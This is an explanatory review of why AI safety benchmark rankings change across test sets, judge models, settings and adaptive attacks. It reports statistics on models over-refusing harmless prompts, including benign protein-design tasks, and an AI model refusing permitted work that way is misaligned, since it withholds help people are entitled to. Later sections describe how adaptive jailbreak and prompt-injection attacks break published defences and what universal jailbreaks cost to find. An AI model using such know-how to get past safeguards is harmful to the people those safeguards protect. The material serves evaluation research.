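Models can change places in a refusal ranking from one test set to another because they refuse different prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared newer models on FalseReject-Test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, while GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. A test set with more of the prompts that only GPT-4.5 refuses would favour Claude, and vice versa.

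### A larger comparison of OR-Bench and XSTest

Al Hasan and Biswas used nearly all of OR-Bench, with more than 80,000 harmless prompts, and all of XSTest. Their results table lists 22 models, one more than the text mentions. Of the 220 pairs of models without ties, 42 (19%) reverse order between the two sets, the same rate as among the eight older models.

Chance explains fewer of these 42 reversals. In about 19 of them, the gap between the two models is too large on both test sets to be explained by sampling error, according to an unpaired test. Airavata accounts for 13 of the 42, because it had the highest over-refusal rate on OR-Bench but refused only seven of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Without Airavata, 15% of pairs reverse order.

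Another clear reversal involves Teuken 7B and Llama 3 8B. Teuken refused 20.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and Llama 7.6%, while on OR-Bench the rates were 4.6% and 11.1%. (The paper gives lower XSTest rates, apparently because Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. The order is the same either way.)

Al Hasan and Biswas also used two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, to score the answers. The two sets of scores correlated closely for over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but much less for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). A refusal is usually easy to recognize, but it is harder to decide whether an answer with warnings and partial help is harmful. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one scorer and 1.12% with the other.

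The low correlation somewhat overstates the disagreement. About two-thirds of the harmful-compliance rates on the three sets with toxic prompts are below 1%, and when most values are that close together, small differences between sets can greatly reduce a correlation.

A human check did not settle which scorer was better. One of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the scorers supposedly disagreed, and sided with Llama on 47 and Qwen on 41. Those counts can't both be right, because the reviewer could not side with both scorers on an answer where they disagreed. The paper's appendix also reports that the scorers agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to review.

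### Refusal rates on biology prompts

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, argue that ranking models by how often they refuse gives the wrong order even on a single test set. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The task stays the same, but the target changes:

- Benign: a human protein with no biosecurity warnings.
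- Borderline: a protein from a pathogen that requires high-security laboratories or is a World Health Organization priority.
- Dual-use: a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

Nineteen models answered each of the 141 prompts five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure whether models refused the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

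J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses both equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. These are the seven models that refused most often:

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J | Rank by J, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 13 |
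| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.677 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 1 |

Among these seven models, 17 of the 20 untied pairs swap order when ranked by J instead of overall refusal rate. Among all 19 models, only 29 of 166 pairs do (17%), mainly because models that refuse very little rank low on both measures. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.7, which refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones, because 4.6 already refused them all. Opus 4.7 therefore ranks above 4.6 by overall refusal rate but below it by J.

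J is also flawed, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct even though these prompts have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the basis of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore recalculated J with 15 requests that had explicitly harmful aims in place of the dual-use prompts. Nemotron 3 Super 120B rose from 0.064 to 0.889, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.132 to 0.922. Both models refuse most openly harmful requests but help with most dual-use research, which some biologists would consider the right policy.

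Grok's first place is also uncertain. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 2.7 standard errors if the five answers to each prompt are independent, but only 1.2 if a model always responds to a given prompt the same way. The true figure is between the two.

### Do different safety benchmarks agree?

Over-refusal is only one part of safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank in the same order across kinds of risk. They ran 12 models on AgentHarm (harmful tasks from users), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads), and ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to reach a target).

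They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which extends the idea of Kendall's tau to more than two rankings. Each model's ranks on the separate benchmarks are added together. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. If every benchmark gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If all models have the same total, W is 0. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

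Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results (p = 0.94), so the benchmarks' rankings agreed slightly less than unrelated rankings would on average. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Ten of the 11 tied at zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranked the models. Recalculating W from the published scores with the standard correction for ties gives about 0.19, which is still no evidence of agreement.

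This result depends heavily on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks use planted instructions. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that highly capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones, but this fits poorly with the 0%. Reading AgentDojo's scale backwards would produce the same pattern. If AgentDojo's ranking were reversed, W would be about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), which is moderate agreement between the benchmarks. The published scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

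Even a correctly measured W near zero would not mean that the benchmarks are unreliable. A model can refuse harmful tasks from users and still follow planted instructions, so tests of the two may rank models differently. Tests of the same weakness should agree more, and Li and colleagues found that they did. Across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.76 to 0.92, a pair flip rate of roughly 4% to 12%. Differences in what is being tested are a weaker explanation for disagreement between over-refusal test sets, which are supposed to measure the same tendency. Even where that explanation holds, the disagreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to combine different benchmarks into one safety score.

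Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined how reliable such a combined score would be. The study tested six models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise its work into several steps or calls. From the five models with complete results, Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient:

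G = variance from lasting differences between models / (that variance + variance from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds)

G measures how well the models' average scores would predict their ranking on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That range includes both a useless score and a fairly reliable one, so it doesn't prove that combined scores fail. Gringras concludes only that the data can't justify using a combined score to decide whether to release a model.

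The interval is wide despite 60,112 scored answers because its width depends mainly on the number of models and benchmarks. Different models did well on different benchmarks, which was the largest source of variance, and adding prompts to each benchmark would not change that. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a combined score of this kind, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, in December. It covers 56 models and uses five tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreak techniques. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

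The ranking can depend on how much weight refusals get. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B scores 90% on both. In a weighted average, A ranks first only if refusals count for more than two-thirds of the score.

The index avoids some disagreements over labels by concentrating on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaving out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment. But Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters, and tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker would face, but not necessarily how a company would deploy an open-weight model. The article presenting the index gives no margin of error for the score, so readers can't tell which models with similar scores are effectively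 tied.

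## Changing the scorer or the test settings

Two teams can test the same models on the same prompts and publish different rankings because they scored the answers differently or used different test settings. In the re-runs below, the share of pairs that changed order ranged from about 3% to 74%. Rankings of attacks changed the most, and rankings of models changed much less.

### From an answer to a verdict

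A scorer's verdict depends on its judge model, rubric, rating scale and cut-off.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the scorers of five benchmarks. The last column applies each rubric to an invented answer. A user asks how criminals exploit data breaches, and the chat model says it can't help with theft, then explains in general terms why leaked personal records are valuable.

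| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as harmful | Scale | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | Yes or no | Harmful |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | Yes or no | Probably harmful |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that violates a policy | 1 to 5, harmful from 4 | Borderline |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 0 to 1 | Borderline |
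| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | Yes or no | Safe |

A single rating point can change how a borderline answer is labeled. If the StrongREJECT scorer rates an answer 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, the score is (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. Under the common rule that only scores above 0.5 count as harmful, the answer is labeled safe. A specificity rating of 3 would raise the score to 0.625 and change the label to harmful.

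Judge models are also slightly inconsistent. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta gave nine leading models the same items again, sometimes with trivial changes to the prompt. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average. The researchers chose items likely to cause uncertainty, so the rate on ordinary items is probably lower. Random changes like these partly cancel out in a large test, unlike the systematic errors described next.

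### Errors that shift the level and errors that change the order

Like guard models, scorers have a recall and a false-alarm rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a standard formula to relate a model's measured rate to its true one. For harmful answers it reads

measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If the scorer's recall and false-alarm rate are the same for two models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (recall − false-alarm rate). As long as J is positive, the gap shrinks but the models stay in the same order. If the error rates differ between the models, the order can reverse.

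| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 10% | 15% |
| Measured with 90% recall and 5% false alarms for both | 13.5% | 17.8% |
| Measured with 12% false alarms for A | 19.8% | 17.8% |

Model A might attach long explanations to its refusals, which the scorer misclassifies as compliance. If the scorer's false-alarm rate on A's answers exceeds 9.7%, A looks more harmful than B. Missing B's harmful answers could have the same effect, but the scorer's miss rate would have to be much higher because most answers are harmless. Its recall on B's answers would have to fall from 90% to below 62%.

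Scorer errors make a comparison harder even when the error rates are the same for both models. If the scorer has a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% for each model, the measured gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. Detecting the smaller gap with 80% power would take about 5,400 items per model instead of 680, assuming each model is tested on a separate sample.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction. Researchers compare the scorer with human labels on a sample of answers, estimate its recall and false-alarm rate, and solve the formula for the true rate:

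true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The correction can make a comparison worse if researchers estimate the scorer's errors on one model and apply them to another. In the example, using B's error rates for both models gives a corrected rate of 17.4% for A and 15% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap is slightly larger than before. Estimating the error rates separately for each model recovers the true rates of 10% for A and 15% for B.

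Fiedler found such a failure on real data, although the questions tested knowledge rather than safety. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. Applying a shared correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The same judge did better on mathematics questions, but its raw verdicts still showed one model ahead by 4.6 points when the other actually led by 0.3.

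### What people found when they checked the scorers

The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which human checks raised Claude's score more than o1's, is one sign that safety scorers make different errors on different models. A larger check comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT scorer had flagged as harmful, from four models under five types of attack. The labellers considered 5,205 of these answers, or 78%, harmless. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

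The team then tested four other scorers on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The scorers were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. When the harmful requests were not disguised, HarmBench's scorer was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the cut-off did not help much. For another scorer, JailJudge, the AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

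The scorers are more accurate in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because the team labelled only answers that the first scorer had flagged. That leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to score. It also leaves out any harmful answers the first scorer missed, so the team couldn't count them.

Scorer errors can favour one attack over another. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. The attack with the highest uncorrected rate fell to last place. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 90 harmless answers will produce at least one false alarm about 60% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

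Using several scorers is only a partial safeguard. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak defence, reports results under several judges because their verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated. But Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some requests, the scorers were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

Published benchmarks usually differ in both prompts and scorers, so when two of them disagree, it's unclear which difference is responsible. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two effects by pairing each of the five benchmarks' prompt sets with each of the five scorers. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same saved answers, so differences between scorers can't come from random variation in the models' answers.

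The harmful rate depended heavily on the scorer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, it averaged 97% with that benchmark's own scorer, about 45% with StrongREJECT's, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effects of scorers and prompts by calculating how much each model's harmful rate varied when they changed one and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points, when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompt. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided). They call this result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small.

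A strict scorer could lower every model's rate by the same amount, producing a large standard deviation without changing the order, so the ranks are more direct evidence of reordering. Two models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing always ranked among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine rank positions, and two other specialist models, one medical and one financial, each moved across six. These ranges reflect changes in prompts as well as scorers, and chance contributes too, because middle-ranked models tend to have similar scores.

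Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average Spearman correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was about 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The researchers read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as general explanations of how a harm occurs and refusals followed by a discussion of the topic. Benchmarks may also use the same category name for different kinds of prompts.

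### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Small changes to a judge model's instructions can change the scores, even when the model and the definition of harm stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 text requests. Zhang wrote four types of instruction, with three wordings of each. The types differed in whether the judge was told to break the answer into claims or assess it as a whole, and in whether the judge was described as an expert.

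DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 wordings. Most of this variation came from rewording within a type. Calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator", along with other small changes, raised DeepSeek's rate from 15.3% to 33.3%. Copyright requests, a quarter of the test, accounted for most of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across wordings, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category.

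The models' order changed much less, because wordings that raised one model's rate usually raised the others' too. The pair flip rate counted directly from the published rates is 2.9%, lower than the 5.5% implied by the mean tau of 0.89. The 12 wordings make 66 pairs of rankings with 15 pairs of models in each, or 990 comparisons, of which 29 are reversals and another 33 involve a tie.

Only two pairs of models ever change order on those rates, GLM-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with Claude. Claude was therefore judging its own answers in both cases. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Claude was lenient towards itself or which wording was most accurate.

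Zhang also divided the 12 wordings among three judge models. The mean tau fell to 0.74, equivalent to a flip rate of about 13%. GLM-5's average harmful rate was 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. The wording explains GLM-5's high rate better than the choice of judge does, because GLM-5 used only the third wording of each type, and Claude's average with those same four wordings was 17.0%.

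### Two scorers on five million answers

Beyer and colleagues compared two of the most common scorers, the fine-tuned judges from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on a far larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using HarmBench's 300 non-copyright requests, and scored 5,269,564 answers with both judges.

StrongREJECT's scorer consistently gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The difference could affect rankings because its size varied. It reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, and it varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

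Suppose switching from HarmBench's scorer to StrongREJECT's lowers one model's rate by 2 points and another's by 24. If HarmBench's scorer rated the second model less safe by less than 22 points, the switch will reverse their order. Beyer and colleagues warn of such reversals but don't count them. They also lacked human labels for these answers, so their comparison shows that at least one scorer is biased, but not which one.

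### From first place to last

The most extreme reversal comes from a much smaller test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models with 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score and counts scores above 0.5.
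- A Qwen3 model applies StrongREJECT's rubric, also with a cut-off of 0.5.

A translation-based attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching and in 94 (62.7%) under the classifier, ranking first under both. Under the Qwen3 scorer, it succeeded in four cases (2.7%) and ranked last. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching counts as a success.

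The other attacks also changed rank. Switching from keyword matching to the Qwen3 scorer reversed the order of 20 of the 27 untied pairs of attacks (74%), more than the average for two unrelated rankings. Switching from the classifier to the Qwen3 scorer also reversed 20 pairs, but switching from keyword matching to the classifier reversed only 4 of 26 (15%).

The three models, however, kept the same order under every scorer. These are their average attack success rates across the eight attacks:

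| Scorer | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's rubric | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three models faced the same attacks, so a scorer's bias for or against a particular attack affected all of them to some extent. This made the models' ranking more stable than the attacks' ranking, but with only three models, few pairs could have switched places.

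The Qwen3 scorer probably comes closest to measuring what most readers mean by success, but Nguyen and colleagues did not validate it against independent labels. Two of the attacks, including the one that ranked first under this scorer, used the same Qwen3 model to write or select prompts. The top attack's lead may therefore be partly due to sharing a model with the scorer.

### Sampling and the number of attempts

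Changing the rules for generating answers can reverse a ranking even when the scorer stays the same. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack on Vicuna succeeded on 64% of requests and another on 32%. The first could generate up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both had a limit of five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. Both gaps are too large to be chance on 50 requests. But the researchers also changed how the first attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

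Repeating requests can raise the measured success rate even without an attack. Llama 2 gave no successful answers when asked each of the 50 original requests once. When it answered each request 100 times, at least one answer counted as a success for 100% of requests under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 scorer. The researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

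These answers varied because the researchers used a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the labels for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 876 prompts flipped at a rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. More than half of the prompts still received the same label under every configuration.

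In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that settings like these are part of what an attack success rate measures. In their analogy, comparing rates from different conditions is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

### Templates, filters and numeric precision

Some settings are so technical that papers often omit them. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Each set-up included a chat template (the fixed text and markers around a conversation), a token filter (which determines the word fragments the attack may use), and a numeric precision (how finely the computer stores the model's weights).

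| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict filter, 16-bit precision | 77% |
| Template from the software library Hugging Face | 85% |
| The attack software's usual filter | 78% |
| Filter that allows non-standard characters | 73% |
| 8-bit precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Each row after the first changes one thing. The five set-ups with a system prompt range from 71% to 85%. Part of this range could be chance, because each result comes from 100 requests. Five identical tests on separate samples of that size would typically span about 10 points, though these tests should vary less because they used the same requests. Chance can't explain the 30-point drop when the system prompt is removed. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space at the start of the model's answer cut the success rate from 91% to 63%.

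None of these tests compared two defences, so they don't provide a flip rate. Their results matter most when researchers copy a competing defence's score from an earlier publication instead of testing that defence again. A defence could then appear 14 points better only because its developers used a different template and precision.

### Prompt templates for guard models

Young tested how much guard models depend on their prompt template by running five guards on all 1,445 prompts with seven templates. Six templates were in the styles of particular guards, and one was generic.

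| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 points |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 points |

Qwen3Guard always ranked first and Granite second, but the order of the other three depended on the template. ShieldGemma was third with four of the templates, fourth with one and last with two. Across all pairs of templates, two guards swapped order in 28 of 210 comparisons, a pair flip rate of 13%. Among the bottom three guards, the rate was 28 in 63, or 44%.

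Some of this variation comes from unreadable answers, which made up 13% to 21% of Nemotron's. A company would normally run each guard with its own template, and that setup gives the same order here as Young's main test. The reversals therefore matter mainly for comparisons that use one template for every guard. They can also matter when a guard's own template works best on its developer's tests but not on the new ones. For example, ShieldGemma scored 63.2% with its own template, 6.1 points below its best result.

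## Jailbreak defences re-tested by attackers who adapt

The re-runs described so far changed the prompts, the scorer or the settings, but few let an attacker adapt to a particular defence. Real attackers can rewrite a blocked prompt and keep trying until something works. When researchers test defences this way, attack success rates usually rise steeply. The effect on rankings is harder to measure, because defences that fail against almost every attack score similarly.

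### What a static attack set measures

A static attack set is a fixed list of attack prompts that someone wrote before testing the defence. The attack success rate is an average over that list, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and it doesn't have to be on the list.

Suppose a defence blocks any prompt that contains a certain phrase, and all 100 prompts on a test list contain it. The defence will stop all 100, and it would also stop 10,000 from the same source. The larger test would lower the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the attack success rate from 3.6% to 0.04%, yet an attacker who left out the phrase would get through every time. The interval applies only to prompts from that source, so adding more of them can't reveal the weakness. Prompts from a new source might, as they did for guard models, but their writers still haven't seen how this defence reacts. An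 adaptive attacker finds out, usually by trying a prompt, looking at the result and revising.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the re-test, the rate was above 90% for most defences.

For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. An automated search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. Another method trained an attacker model by trial and error, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked successful attacks by hand, which matters because scorer errors build up over many attempts.

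Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The other ten defences target prompt injection. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2% on a static test.

The attacker's score stayed clearly below 90% against two defences. Attacks on PIGuard, a filter, succeeded 71% of the time. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task with just over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against a third defence, MELON, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

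Even the static results depended on the model behind the defence. Static attacks against a defence called Spotlighting succeeded 1% of the time when it protected MetaSecAlign, a model itself trained to resist injections. When it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 28% of the time, barely less than the 30% with no defence.

### Did the order change?

Nasr and colleagues warn that their main results are not comparable across defences, because they used different benchmarks to match the original papers. However, their appendix reports static and adaptive results for seven of the defences on a shared set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, apart from some tasks left out for Protect AI. These are the attack success rates with two of the four underlying models:

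| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, static | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
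| **Pairs reversed** | | 3 of 18 (17%) | | 9 of 20 (45%) |

With MetaSecAlign as the underlying model, 6 of 16 untied pairs reversed, which brings the total to 18 of 54 (33%). With GPT-5 Mini, every static rate was 0%, so there was no initial ranking to reverse. The adaptive rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

The static attacks had not established which defence was better in any of the 18 pairs that reversed. Under those attacks, the defences in each pair differed by at most 10 points, or eight scenarios out of 80, a gap too small to be significant in an unpaired test.

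PIGuard did keep first place. With all three models, it had the lowest static rate (tied with MELON on two) and the lowest adaptive rate. Its adaptive lead over the runner-up was at least 18 points each time, too large to be explained by chance. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its lead may come from blocking harmless material.

The ranking under adaptive attack also depends on what the attacker knows. MELON's 95% with Llama matches the result for an attacker who knew its design. The result for an attacker who didn't know the design was 76%. With that figure, MELON would rank second instead of fourth, and two of the nine reversals would disappear.

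### One attempt or a hundred

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A defence that lets through 2% of attempts will fail against 87% of attackers who try 100 times (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Under the formula, two defences that face the same number of attempts always keep the same order, because a higher p always gives a higher result. But the order can reverse if some requests are easier to get through than others. Suppose defence A lets through 2% of attempts on every request. Defence B stops every attempt on 90% of requests but lets through half the attempts on the other 10%, which is 5% overall.

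| Attempts per request | A: requests broken | B: requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 100, using the formula with the average rate | 87% | 99% |

A is better against an attacker who tries once, and B is better against one who tries six or more times. The formula badly overestimates B's failures because it treats all requests as equally vulnerable. It can also overestimate attackers' success when their attempts are near-copies that tend to fail together, and underestimate it when they learn from failed attempts.

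The query budget probably affects the ranking of two real defences in the same appendix. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search broke Prompt Sandwiching in 69% of scenarios and MELON in 71%, practically a tie. But half of the successes against Prompt Sandwiching came within 38 queries, compared with 110 for MELON, so MELON would probably have looked clearly better with a limit of 100 queries.

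The contest's results depend heavily on what is counted. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual among those who tried them all succeeded in 75%, and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. All the defences therefore did equally badly when judged by whether anyone got through, but the success rate per submission ranged from 0% (after rounding) to 44%.

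Those rates per submission are also hard to interpret. For five defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence, on six model configurations each. The success rate was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons. The defences didn't necessarily backfire, because a rate per submission partly reflects who took part and when they stopped. Contestants' skill varied widely, and they often kept submitting after their first success because the contest rewarded short prompts.

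### How two leaderboards handle budgets and private items

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, ranks models by how often a single attempt breaks them. This is true of both its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks and its Arena, a series of public contests in which people adapt their attacks to anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, the rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of breaking Terra at least once and would almost certainly break Nemotron. The 38-fold difference per attempt would then matter little against a very persistent attacker, though it would still matter against a casual one.

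Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes contamination a less likely explanation for a good score, but outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same items.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures the budget in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They combined known techniques into 1,500 attack variants. To save money, they screened each variant on eight requests per area, re-tested the promising ones on another 24, and ran those that passed both rounds on all 72.

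| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |

The expert-chosen variants serve as a re-run with a stronger attacker. They produced many more jailbreaks, but none of the five pairs of models that were not tied changed order, partly because the gaps between them are large.

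The average cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated a stricter estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives less weight to near-duplicates. For cyberattacks, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that breaking Grok costs $24. The stricter estimate is $206. When the team varied the assumptions behind the stricter estimate, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

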